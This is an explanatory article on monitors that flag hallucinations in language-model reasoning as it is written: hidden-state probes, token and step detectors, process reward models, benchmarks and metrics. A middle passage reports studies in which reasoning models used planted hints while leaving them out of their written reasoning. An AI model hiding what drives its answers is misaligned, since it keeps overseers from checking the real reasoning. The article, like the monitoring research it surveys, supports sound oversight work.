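# What a real-time hallucination monitor can show a human reviewer about a model's reasoning

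## What a monitor sees and what a reviewer needs from it

A hallucination monitor follows a language model's output as it is generated and reports passages that are likely to be wrong. It may read only the text, or also the numbers the model computes to produce each word. A human reviewer uses the reports to decide whether to rely on the answer. The simplest report is a verdict, such as one score for the whole answer. A monitor can also mark a word or a step, show how a score changed during the reasoning, give a reason with a source, or point to something inside the model.

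Language models write one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, first write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers divide the trace into steps, usually of one sentence each. In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) collected traces from three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each. The traces averaged between 18 and 32 steps, depending on the model.

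To choose the next token, the model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers for every token, called its hidden state. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that recurs in this research, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A person can rarely interpret a single number, but together the numbers hold information about the text so far, and a small classifier called a probe can learn to extract some of it. Researchers build a probe without changing the language model. They label a set of steps as right or wrong, record the hidden states on those steps, and fit a formula that predicts the labels from the numbers. The simplest formula is p = σ(w · h + b), which multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability p with the function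 σ.

### The Hubble example

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its error-detection system with a simple question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992 = 33. Hubble was launched in 1990, so the correct answer is 35.

The step with the date is false. The subtraction is valid, since 33 follows from 1992, but the answer is wrong because the date is wrong. A monitor that labels the answer "wrong" is correct, but the reviewer still has to redo the work. Marking all three places is also defensible, but it gives the reviewer three marks for one mistake. The most useful output depends on what the reviewer wants to know.

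| Reviewer's question | Answer for the Hubble trace | What a monitor needs in order to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the error? | In the date, "1992" | A mark on a word or step |
| When did the reasoning go wrong? | At the step with the date, before any arithmetic | A judgement on each step as it appears |
| Why is the content wrong? | Hubble launched in 1990 | A source, or a check of the inference |
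| Why did the model write it? | The trace gives no indication | Experiments on the model |
| How can I check? | Look up the launch, then redo the subtraction | A link to the source and to the steps that depend on the date |

"Where" and "when" have the same answer here because the trace is short. In a trace of sixty steps, a reviewer may first notice something odd near the end, long after the faulty premise was introduced. Lu and colleagues separate the two questions with two scores. The step score estimates the probability that the current step introduces false or unsupported content, and the prefix score estimates the probability that the reasoning so far, as a whole, has gone wrong. On the Hubble trace, an ideal monitor would give the date a high step score and the subtraction a low one, while the prefix score would rise at the date and stay high.

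Two small studies offer some evidence of what reviewers ask for. Chen and colleagues gave nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, an example trace with errors in it. Several found it too long to hold in mind, and four could not trace premises to conclusions. To verify a step, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew, and one wanted a tool that would go through each step and flag possible errors. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and journalists from five continents about automated fact-checking. The participants wanted explanations that trace the system's reasoning, refer to specific evidence, and show uncertainty and missing information. However, fact-checkers judge public claims rather than reasoning traces, and what people in either study asked for may not help them catch errors.

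### What counts as a hallucination

In the broad sense, a hallucination is false or unsupported content stated as true. In a reasoning trace, the term also covers inferences that do not follow. Researchers do not agree on a definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers on text models from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, all with "hallucination" in the title. The word meant any factual error in 40% of the papers, a confident error in 35%, output unfaithful to a given document or context in 21%, and output that contradicts itself in 4%.

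The Hubble trace shows why the choice matters. Its date is a factual error, stated confidently. If the model had added "but I'm not sure", the date would still be a factual error but no longer a confident one. The date is not unfaithful to a document, because the question came without one, and the trace is consistent with itself. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness to a source. If the user had supplied an article that misprinted the year as 1992, a model that repeated the misprint would be faithful but wrong, and one that wrote 1990 would be correct but unsupported by the article.

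Kim and colleagues argue that only confident errors should be called hallucinations, because an admission of doubt already warns the reader. They also found that existing detectors give these confident errors lower scores than errors where the model admits doubt. They ran seven uncertainty-based detectors on short factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and sorted the models' failures by repeating each question in many wordings, some with an invitation to say "I don't know". When a model never answered correctly but admitted doubt under at least one wording, the detectors gave a mean score of 0.57. When it erred without ever admitting doubt, the mean was 0.42, and the detectors missed half of these cases. Results varied widely between detectors, but a monitor can score well overall largely by catching the errors that readers were already most likely to question.

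### Explaining the error, the verdict and the model

A reviewer who asks "Why is this flagged?" may want any of three explanations. An explanation of the error gives the correct fact, that Hubble launched in 1990, and a page that confirms it. An explanation of the detector's verdict identifies which words, probabilities or parts of the hidden state raised the monitor's score. An explanation of the model's computation describes the process inside the language model that led it to write "1992" instead of "1990".

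A note can correctly explain an error without explaining why the monitor flagged it. Suppose a probe gives a wrong launch date for Hubble a score of 0.9, and a second language model then writes a note saying that Hubble launched in 1990. The note explains the error but not the score, since the probe may have learned to give high scores to any sentence with a date in it. A reviewer who sees the flag and the note side by side could easily take the note as the reason for the flag, and would then trust the probe too much on the next date.

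The cause of the model's mistake is the hardest of these to establish. Kim and colleagues use a partial test that needs no access to the model's internals. They reword the question several ways, without adding hints, and check whether the model answers any version correctly. If it does, the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, and if it doesn't, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. About ten rewordings gave stable labels in their experiments, so the test suits a later investigation better than a live display.

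A reviewer can read the cause from the reasoning trace only if the steps in it correspond to what actually produced the answer. This is a different kind of faithfulness from faithfulness to a source. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested it by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. The researchers checked that the models had used the hints, then looked for mentions of them in the traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, 39% of the time. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

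The exact percentages may not hold in other settings. Anthropic points out that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, whereas a harder task might force the model to write out its real reasoning. Other tests of the same model give different rates. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that Cornish and Rogers tested the model on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports omissions on ordinary benchmark questions without planted hints.

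Checking the content of a trace is still worthwhile, because a claim such as "launched in 1992" is false whatever produced it. However, a text-only monitor cannot flag an influence that never appears in the trace.

### Levels of access, and what real time demands

Researchers usually sort detectors by how much of the model each one can read. Black-box methods use only text. Gray-box methods also use the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. White-box methods use hidden states and other internal signals. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) uses these definitions, but Belikova and Rykov count token probabilities as white-box, so the label alone does not show what a method requires.

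At step ten, a real-time monitor can use only the question and the first ten steps, so it cannot check the reasoning against the final answer. It must also deliver its result while the reviewer can still act on it.

A monitor that reads only text can work on any model whose text it can obtain. It can ask a second model to judge a step, look up a claim, or have the model answer several times and compare the results. All of these checks add time at each step. The provider may also not disclose the full reasoning text. In March 2026, Chen and colleagues listed what seven providers disclosed. OpenAI and Google gave both chat users and developers only summaries of the reasoning. Anthropic gave developers the raw trace and chat users a summary, while xAI gave chat users a summary and developers nothing. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw trace to both groups. A monitor that works from a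 summary can miss errors that the summary leaves out.

A model produces token probabilities along with the tokens, so a monitor can continuously update a measure such as perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probability to its own words, with almost no extra computation. Commercial services often expose these probabilities, as *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) notes. Some gray-box methods are still slow. Semantic entropy, for example, requires sampling several answers, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they are spread across those groups.

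Hidden states suit live use because the model computes them anyway and a probe adds only a small calculation. Lu and colleagues score every step without additional generation. However, the monitor needs access to the hidden states, so it has to run where the model runs. Belikova and Rykov observe that a probe is also often tied to one architecture, layer or version of a model. Updating the model may therefore mean retraining the probe.

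### Reading the numbers

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 steps, 100 of which contain an error. It flags 150 steps, and 60 of the flags are right.

- Precision is the share of flags that are right: 60 of 150, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of errors that the monitor flags: 60 of 100, or 60%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of sound steps that it flags by mistake: 90 of 900, or 10%.

Even with a false-positive rate of 10%, most of the flags are wrong because sound steps far outnumber faulty ones. If only 20 of the 1,000 steps contained errors and the monitor kept the same recall and false-positive rate, it would raise 12 correct flags and 98 false ones, lowering precision to 11%. Precision can therefore change when the same detector is used on a different model. In Lu and colleagues' data, 14% of steps were faulty for a distilled DeepSeek model and 39% for a Llama model, so a detector could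 look much less precise on the DeepSeek model, the better reasoner.

All three figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the monitor raises a flag, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. If two faulty steps score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the faulty step scores higher in five of the six pairs of one faulty and one sound step, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

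*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 16 detectors on 17 datasets and four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. On the smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, black-box, gray-box and white-box methods each averaged 0.66, meaning that a wrong answer received a higher score than a correct one about two times in three. Individual white-box methods varied much more, from 0.57 to 0.75, so deeper access to the model raised the best result but did not guarantee a good one. These scores are for finished answers, and finding the faulty step while the model is still writing is a different task. Belikova and Rykov warn against comparing scores across such settings, because each score depends on both the detector and the benchmark.

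Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a monitor gives 50 steps a score of 0.8, about 40 of them should turn out to be wrong. If only 20 are, the scores are too high. AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would turn each 0.8 into a 0.4 but leave AUROC unchanged. The order may be enough for a monitor that only ranks steps for inspection, but a reviewer who reads "80% likely wrong" needs that number to be accurate.

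## Flags on words and on reasoning steps

A monitor can show a reviewer where an error is by flagging a word or short phrase, such as "1992" in the Hubble trace, or a whole reasoning step. A word flag can appear before the model finishes the sentence, and it gives the reviewer one thing to look up. A step flag can't appear until the model finishes the step, but it can cover a mistake that no single word contains, such as a conclusion that does not follow. Researchers have mostly tested word flags on factual prose and step flags on mathematics, so the two sets of results are hard to compare.

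### Names, dates and other entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a detector that flags false entities (names, places, dates, quantities, citations and similar short items) while a model is still writing. Earlier systems for checking long answers extracted claims and searched for evidence on each. From a sentence about Hubble, "It launched in 1992 aboard Discovery", such a system would extract two claims, that Hubble launched in 1992 and that Discovery carried it. The system has to wait for the end of the sentence and may need several searches per claim. The extracted claims also no longer match the original words, so there is no exact set of tokens to flag. An entity has a definite first and last token, and a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it.

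Obeso and colleagues moved the web searches to the training stage. They gave each model thousands of prompts about specialist topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and asked for as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, then picked out the entities in each response and labelled them as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations, so a flag from their detector means that an entity is false or that a search could not confirm it. An entity also had to be right in its context, so 1992 counts as false if it is given as the year of Hubble's launch.

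The detector is a linear probe, p = σ(w · h + b), where p is the probability that a token belongs to a false entity. It reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B).

Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the probe's scores move away from the labels. The obvious loss compares every token with its label, but this asks too much of the probe. In a false phrase such as "born in 2002", perhaps only the last token, "02", is wrong, and "born in" appears in countless true sentences. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined two terms:

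loss = (1 − ω) × token term + ω × span term

The token term compares each token's score with its label. It weights tokens inside entities ten times as heavily as the rest, because most tokens in a response belong to no entity. The span term compares each entity's label with the highest score among its tokens. Suppose the four tokens of a false entity, "born in 2002", score 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The token term penalises the three low scores, while the span term uses only the 0.9, so its penalty is small. In a true entity, a single high score raises the span term, so every token must score low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe learns first from every token and later from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

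*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) provides separate evidence that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. Snel and Oh studied responses from four open models in which annotators had marked the false passages. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy separated the first token of a false passage from true tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but on later tokens it did little better than guessing, probably because a model that has begun a false name can complete it with confidence. Snel and Oh used token probabilities rather than hidden states, and the most informative token was the first, not the last as in "born in 2002". Both cases still favour a detector that needs only one high score per phrase.

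A live monitor must also determine how much text to highlight around that token. Obeso and colleagues scored only the text inside entity boundaries that the labelling model had already supplied, so a false alarm on an ordinary word did not count. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to predict whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it, and another to evaluate the extracted entity.

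On long factual answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Adding adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights inside the model's layers, raised its AUROC to 0.90. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the probe with adapters found 72% of the false entities, while semantic entropy found 39%. The probes did equally well on medical questions of a kind they weren't trained on. Asking a model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.68. Adapters alter the model's output because the model and the probe share the changed layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, penalizing these alterations kept them very small, and the probe still reached an AUROC of 0.89.

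Even with the best version, a reviewer still has a lot to check. If one entity in five is false, a detector with these rates correctly flags 144 of the 200 false entities in every 1,000, misses the other 56, and wrongly flags 80 true ones. Obeso and colleagues do not consider it reliable enough for production. When they used it to make models abstain, reducing errors by a useful amount also removed about half of the correct answers.

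The labels contain errors. A human annotator who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them, with a margin of about ten points either way because the sample was small. In a second check, the researchers reworded Wikipedia passages and planted 904 factual errors in them. The labelling process caught 729, or 80.6%, and wrongly marked 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed the other 175 errors because it never picked out the altered phrases, but it correctly labelled every altered phrase it did pick out. In training, a false phrase that the labeller overlooks counts as background text, so the probe learns to give it a low score. The heavier weight on entity tokens limits this effect. Obeso and colleagues warn that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to check than the errors models make on their own.

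The same probes also worked on mathematics, which has few entities to look up. On 500 competition problems, the linear probe for Llama-3.3-70B separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.86. Each solution was scored by its highest-scoring token, so the result doesn't show whether the highest score falls on the mistake.

### Words in free-form reasoning

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) did test whether a detector could locate hallucinations within a text, in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Their detector, TokenHD, is a small language model that takes a problem and its solution as text and gives every token a score between 0 and 1. It doesn't need access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the solution, and the text doesn't have to be divided into steps.

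A web search cannot label a faulty inference, so Min and colleagues used other language models as critics. Four critics read solutions by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and quoted the parts they judged wrong. 64% of the quoted fragments matched the solution exactly, and an automatic repair step raised this to 98%. The researchers had each critic read a solution several times, averaged its marks, and weighted the critics by how well they agreed with stronger models on a small sample. OpenAI's o4-mini received a weight of about 0.6, so a phrase that o4-mini marked on every reading and no other critic marked got a label of about 0.6. The researchers trained the detector on roughly 49,000 solutions labelled this way.

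The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. The largest TokenHD model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 64.6 on the tokens of flawed solutions to MATH-500 problems, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, scored 63.6. QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model and one of the critics, scored 55.1, and o4-mini scored 71.4. On sound solutions, the largest detector left 98.7% of tokens unmarked. A detector small enough to run beside another model with little added compute can therefore place flags about as well as some of the critics used to train it.

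GPT-5 and o3 supplied the correct answers for these tests, so the scores measure agreement with two stronger models. Human raters, with help from a further model, rated a sample of the mathematics and science labels 4.63 out of 5. Min and colleagues also report that TokenHD beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large detector that scores steps, by 30 points on MATH-500. That result is weak evidence of which detector is better at finding errors, because they applied the step detector's score for each step to every token in it. A detector that correctly flags a faulty sentence then loses precision on every sound word in that sentence.

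The detector performed worse on text from a different model or on a different subject. On MATH-500 solutions by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, F1 dropped from 64.6 to 41.4, and on two sets of programming problems it was 49.4 and 41.3. Adding code to the training data raised the programming scores to 73.6 and 70.2 but barely helped with the Gemini solutions. Anyone using such a detector with a new model would have to test it again on that model's text.

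Min and colleagues designed TokenHD for finished responses. They built it on Qwen3 models, which process text from left to right, so it could probably score a solution as a model writes it, but they did not test this.

One experiment compared flags on words with flags on paragraphs, using a language model in place of a human reviewer. GPT-4o-mini had up to three attempts to correct its own wrong solutions to MATH-500 problems. It succeeded 16.9% of the time when told only that the answer was wrong, 19.1% with the suspect paragraphs marked, and 19.9% with the suspect words marked. Even with the true error locations, it succeeded only 20.3% of the time. Better placement of the flags could therefore have added very little, because the model's main difficulty was fixing a mistake once it knew where the mistake was.

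### Words checked against a source

When a document or database result comes with the question, a detector can compare the answer with it. *Token-Level Truth*, from the team behind the model-serving software vLLM, describes a detector called HaluGate that works this way. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built, and a lookup tool returns the dates 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, but the model answers that the tower was built in 1950 and is 500 metres tall.

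HaluGate uses three small models in turn. The first decides whether the question needs a factual check, so requests for poems or code skip the other two. The second reads the source, the question and the answer, marks each answer token as supported or unsupported, and joins neighbouring unsupported tokens into phrases. The third compares each of these phrases with the source. If the source contradicts the phrase, as it does with "1950", HaluGate reports an error. If the source neither confirms nor contradicts it, HaluGate calls it unverifiable, and if the source supports the phrase after all, HaluGate drops the flag. The whole process typically takes 76 milliseconds.

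The token marks alone have an F1 of 59%. They miss nearly half of the hallucinations, and a third of the marks are wrong. The comparison stage can remove wrong marks but cannot add missing ones, so the full system must still miss nearly half of the hallucinations. vLLM also tried a single model that would mark tokens and name the reason in one pass, but its F1 was only 21.7%.

HaluGate depends entirely on the source. Without a source, it can only warn that the answer is unverified, and if the lookup tool had returned 1950, HaluGate would not have flagged that date.

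### Scores for whole steps

A process reward model scores each step of a model's reasoning, whereas an outcome reward model scores the finished answer. Developers built process reward models to train reasoning models and guide their search for answers, but these models can also flag errors for people. The score usually depends on the question Q and the steps so far, as ŷᵢ = f(Q, s₁, …, sᵢ). Because this input ends at the current step, the process reward model can score steps while the reasoning model is still writing. Some process reward models output only a number, while others write an analysis of the step before judging it, which takes longer.

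The number's meaning depends on the training labels. Human annotators can judge whether each step is correct, but their time is expensive. A cheaper method has a language model complete the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This label measures whether the model can still succeed from that point. If eight of ten continuations of the Hubble trace corrected "1992", the false step would get a label of 0.8. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, criticise process reward models for this reason. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports results consistent with that criticism. A process reward model trained on automatically derived labels was very poor at locating errors, and the best one in the comparison was trained on labelled steps at large scale.

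### Finding the first wrong step

The standard test of step flags has been ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024. A detector receives a mathematics problem and a step-by-step solution, and must either identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. A process reward model scores each step, and its answer is the first step that scores below a threshold, often 0.5. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) explains that the test stops at the first error because later steps build on the mistake, so it is unclear what it means for one of them to be correct.

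*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the ProcessBench score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones. A detector that always answers "no error" classifies every sound solution correctly but scores zero. On the hardest set of problems, the general-purpose model Llama-3.3-70B recognised 90.5% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 28.2% of the flawed ones, for a score of 43.0.

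*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores from across the benchmark's history. Math-Shepherd, an early process reward model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 31.5, and GPT-4o averaged 61.9. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini (2024) reached 87.9. The paper's own process reward model, with 14 billion parameters, reached 75.8.

The detector has an advantage over a live monitor because it reads the steps that come after the one it is judging. Reasoning models often try an idea that looks wrong and then justify or abandon it. Without the later steps, the detector placed the first error correctly in 49% of cases and named the wrong step in 38%. With them, it named the wrong step in 16%. Reviewers cannot expect the higher accuracy from a monitor that has to judge each step as it appears, although the monitor could withdraw or move a flag once the next few steps arrive.

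ProcessBench has also become too easy to represent current reasoning. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems, and mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading their 1,860 steps. Detectors that did well at finding the first error on ProcessBench did much worse at the same task on Hard2Verify, under the same scoring.

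| Detector | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, general model | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, general model | 58.0 | 2.5 |

The weaker detectors failed mostly by accepting nearly every step, so a reviewer would see a trace with almost no flags. GPT-5, the best of the 29 models tested, scored 69.7 on finding the first error and 85.8 on judging each step. Even a strong detector can therefore judge most steps correctly and still miss the first error.

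Results from 2026 are better in some respects. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), both a new method and the baseline found around 90% of the wrong steps in Hard2Verify. A detector can raise this recall figure by flagging more steps, so it is not comparable with a first-error score. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tests how well models check advanced proofs, and the strongest models scored mostly between 60 and 65. Their main weakness was again accepting flawed proofs. Scores also dropped when the graders required a sound reason and the right location as well as the right verdict, because some models had rejected a bad proof for the wrong reason, which would mislead a reviewer even though the verdict is correct.

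Nearly all of this evidence and most of the training data for process reward models come from mathematics. *LSR-Ben* (2026) extends the first-error test to logic and science.

### Naming the kind of error

A score below 0.5 shows a reviewer which step to check but not what kind of error to look for. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that also names the type of error. It is an ordinary language model with a detailed prompt, and it runs alongside the model it monitors. After each step, it receives the question and all the steps so far, and returns a verdict on the newest step, an error type, a confidence score, a quotation of the faulty words and a short explanation. Because the quotation picks out a phrase within a flagged step, the monitor flags both words and steps. The prompt forbids flagging guesses and open questions, such as "Maybe X is true",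 because a reasoning model has to be free to explore.

| Stage | Error type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the question | Misinterpretation | The trace answers a different question |
| | Missing constraints | It leaves out a condition that the question set |
| | Symbol mapping error | It turns words into the wrong symbols or quantities |
| Reasoning | Logical fallacy | A conclusion does not follow |
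| | Calculation error | The arithmetic or algebra is wrong |
| | Inconsistency | A step contradicts an earlier one |
| Managing the process | Reasoning loop | The same steps recur without progress |
| | Goal deviation | The trace drifts away from the question |
| | Premature conclusion | An answer appears without the steps to support it |

Human annotators looked for errors in 1,000 traces on olympiad-level mathematics. Logical fallacies made up 35% of the errors they found, and calculation errors made up 25%. The three process types together made up less than 2%.

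Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on 450 traces. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the monitoring model, it found the first wrong step in 84.88% of the flawed traces. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, found it in 68.83%. SelfCheckGPT, a hallucination detector that samples several outputs and looks for disagreement between them, found it in 44.36%. When the monitor found the right step, it also named the right type 85.37% of the time, so it got both right in about 72% of flawed traces.

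These figures are probably higher than a reviewer would see in ordinary use. Only one of the five sets of traces contains errors that arose naturally, and the researchers provoked the errors in the other four. They also say they sampled 50 traces from each set, which makes 250 traces rather than 450. Most importantly, the location figure covers only traces that contain an error, so a monitor that flagged something in every trace could do well on it. Wang and colleagues leave the rate of false alarms on sound traces to future work, and nobody can calculate the precision of the flags without it.

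### The Hubble trace under each rule

These detectors and tests use different rules for what counts as an error. The table shows what a perfect detector would mark in the two steps of the Hubble trace under each rule, worked out by hand. A real detector may do worse.

| Rule | "Launched in 1992" | "2025 − 1992 = 33" |
|---|---|---|
| Obeso and colleagues' entity labels | "1992" is false | "33" is false too, if the labeller picks it out |
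| Min and colleagues' guidelines for annotators | "1992" is an error | Unclear, because two guidelines conflict |
| vLLM's comparison with a source that gives 1990 | The source contradicts "1992" | The source does not support "33" |
| First-error test, as in ProcessBench | First wrong step | Outside the test |
| Pandit and colleagues' strict grading | Wrong | Wrong, because it builds on 1992 |
| Wang and colleagues' nine types | Wrong, but no type fits | Sound |

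The date is an error under every rule, but none of the nine types covers a plain factual mistake. The trace contains no misreading of the question, no arithmetic error and no contradiction between steps. The monitor would have to assign the wrong date to an unsuitable type or leave it unflagged. A process reward model trained on mathematics might also accept both steps, since detecting the error requires knowing or looking up the launch year. A probe trained on factual entities or a comparison with a source is better for this trace. If the trace had the right date but then computed 2025 − 1990 = 45, a step checker would be the natural choice.

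### What the flags miss

Some false claims contain only real entities. The sentence "The Hubble Space Telescope replaced the James Webb Space Telescope" names two real telescopes but gets their relationship backwards, so there is no false name or date to flag. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of word flags. Their labeller sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as a statement that someone joined a real academy in a particular year, but half of its marks covered five tokens or fewer. If the model behind it has learned the relevant facts, a step flag suits this kind of error better because it covers the whole statement, though the reviewer then has to work out which part is wrong.

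Omissions are harder to flag, whether the monitor marks words or steps. Suppose a question asks how many full years passed between Hubble's launch and 1 January 2025. A trace gives the launch year as 1990, computes 2025 − 1990 = 35, and answers 35. The year and the subtraction are correct, but Hubble launched in April, so only 34 full years had passed. The trace needed a step about the month, and a monitor cannot highlight a step that the model never wrote. A word flag could fall on the final "35", which would show that the answer is wrong but not why. A step checker could flag the conclusion as unsupported, and Wang and colleagues' monitor could label it "missing constraints". Either of these flags would fall on the step after the gap, so the reviewer would need the written explanation to learn what is missing. Detectors are also weak at finding omissions. The strongest models in *AdvancedMathBench*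 often overlooked logical gaps in plausible proofs.

Researchers disagree about whether to flag a valid step that inherits an error. Min and colleagues tell annotators to mark both errors when one causes another, but also to mark a later step only if it adds an independent mistake. Pandit and colleagues count every step that derives from a mistake as wrong. The choice has a large effect on a detector's measured performance. If a ten-step trace has a false premise in step three and the seven later steps are valid but build on it, a detector that flags only step three gets full marks on a first-error test. Under Pandit and colleagues' rule, the same detector finds one of eight wrong steps, a recall of 12.5%.

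Both conventions have drawbacks for a reviewer. Strict grading produces eight flags for one mistake, and the reviewer has to find the one that matters. A first-error flag points to the source, but the first-error test gives detectors no credit for catching a second, unrelated mistake in step seven. If the detector missed that mistake, a reviewer who corrected step three and trusted the rest would still get a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues' separate step and prefix scores partly solve this, because step seven can get a high score of its own. The reviewer would still not know which later steps depend on step three and need to be redone.

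## Scores that follow the reasoning over time

A flag shows a reviewer that a score crossed a threshold at one place in the trace. A monitor that displays the score at every step also shows whether it rose suddenly or gradually, whether it fell after a correction, and whether it was still high when the model answered. The most detailed attempt at this is the detector with separate step and prefix scores, which Lu and colleagues published in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. They describe its output as "real-time, interpretable evidence".

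The detector works in real time. It is harder to establish that its scores are interpretable, which depends on whether a person can draw correct conclusions from how they change.

### From tokens to a step score

A step contains many tokens, each with its own hidden state, but a probe needs a single list of numbers per step. One option is to average the hidden states of every token since the start of the trace. By step 30, the newest step makes up only about a thirtieth of that average, so an error in it barely changes the numbers. Averaging only within the current step avoids this problem but gives every token equal weight. Hidden states at the end of a sentence hold more information about the sentence than those at the beginning, because each hidden state draws on the tokens before it.

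Lu and colleagues average over the tokens in the current step, giving later tokens more weight. In a step of L tokens, the weight of token j is proportional to exp((j − 1)/(L − 1)). For three tokens, the exponents are 0, 0.5 and 1, and the exponentials are 1, 1.65 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 5.37, gives weights of about 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51. The last token counts 2.72 times as much as the first, however long the step is, so in ordinary sentences the weights differ only slightly from those in a plain average. In a sentence of 30 tokens, the last one gets 5.3% of the weight, compared with 3.3% in a plain average. A probe then converts the weighted average into the step score.

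On Llama-3.1-8B, this score separated faulty from sound steps with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the average over the trace so far. Using only the last token's hidden state gave 0.86, and using only that of the token the model had given the lowest probability gave 0.84. A probe that used 32 statistics about the step's token probabilities, and no hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.75. A monitor limited to token probabilities would therefore lose much of the signal. The choice of layer mattered less. The middle layers were best, with an AUROC of 0.88 at layer 16, but even layer 2 reached 0.83.

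### Training the prefix score

The prefix score comes from a second small predictor, which receives the same weighted average and the current step score. This predictor does not receive its own earlier outputs, so if the prefix score stays high for twenty steps after an error, it is because the hidden states at those steps still carry traces of the error or of the text that followed from it.

Lu and colleagues train this predictor with a loss made of two terms. The anchor term compares the prefix score with a label at every step:

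anchor = (1/T) × Σ wₜ × BCE(prefix scoreₜ, labelₜ)

Here T is the number of steps, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the score assigns to the correct label. If the label is "wrong", a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The weight wₜ is 1 at every step except the last, where the researchers choose a larger number because the prefix score at that step serves as the verdict on the whole trace.

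The other term penalises a prefix score that lags behind a high step score:

lagₜ = max(0, step scoreₜ − prefix scoreₜ)

synchronisation = Σ lagₜ² × step scoreₜ²

| Step score | Prefix score | Lag | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 × 0.09 = 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

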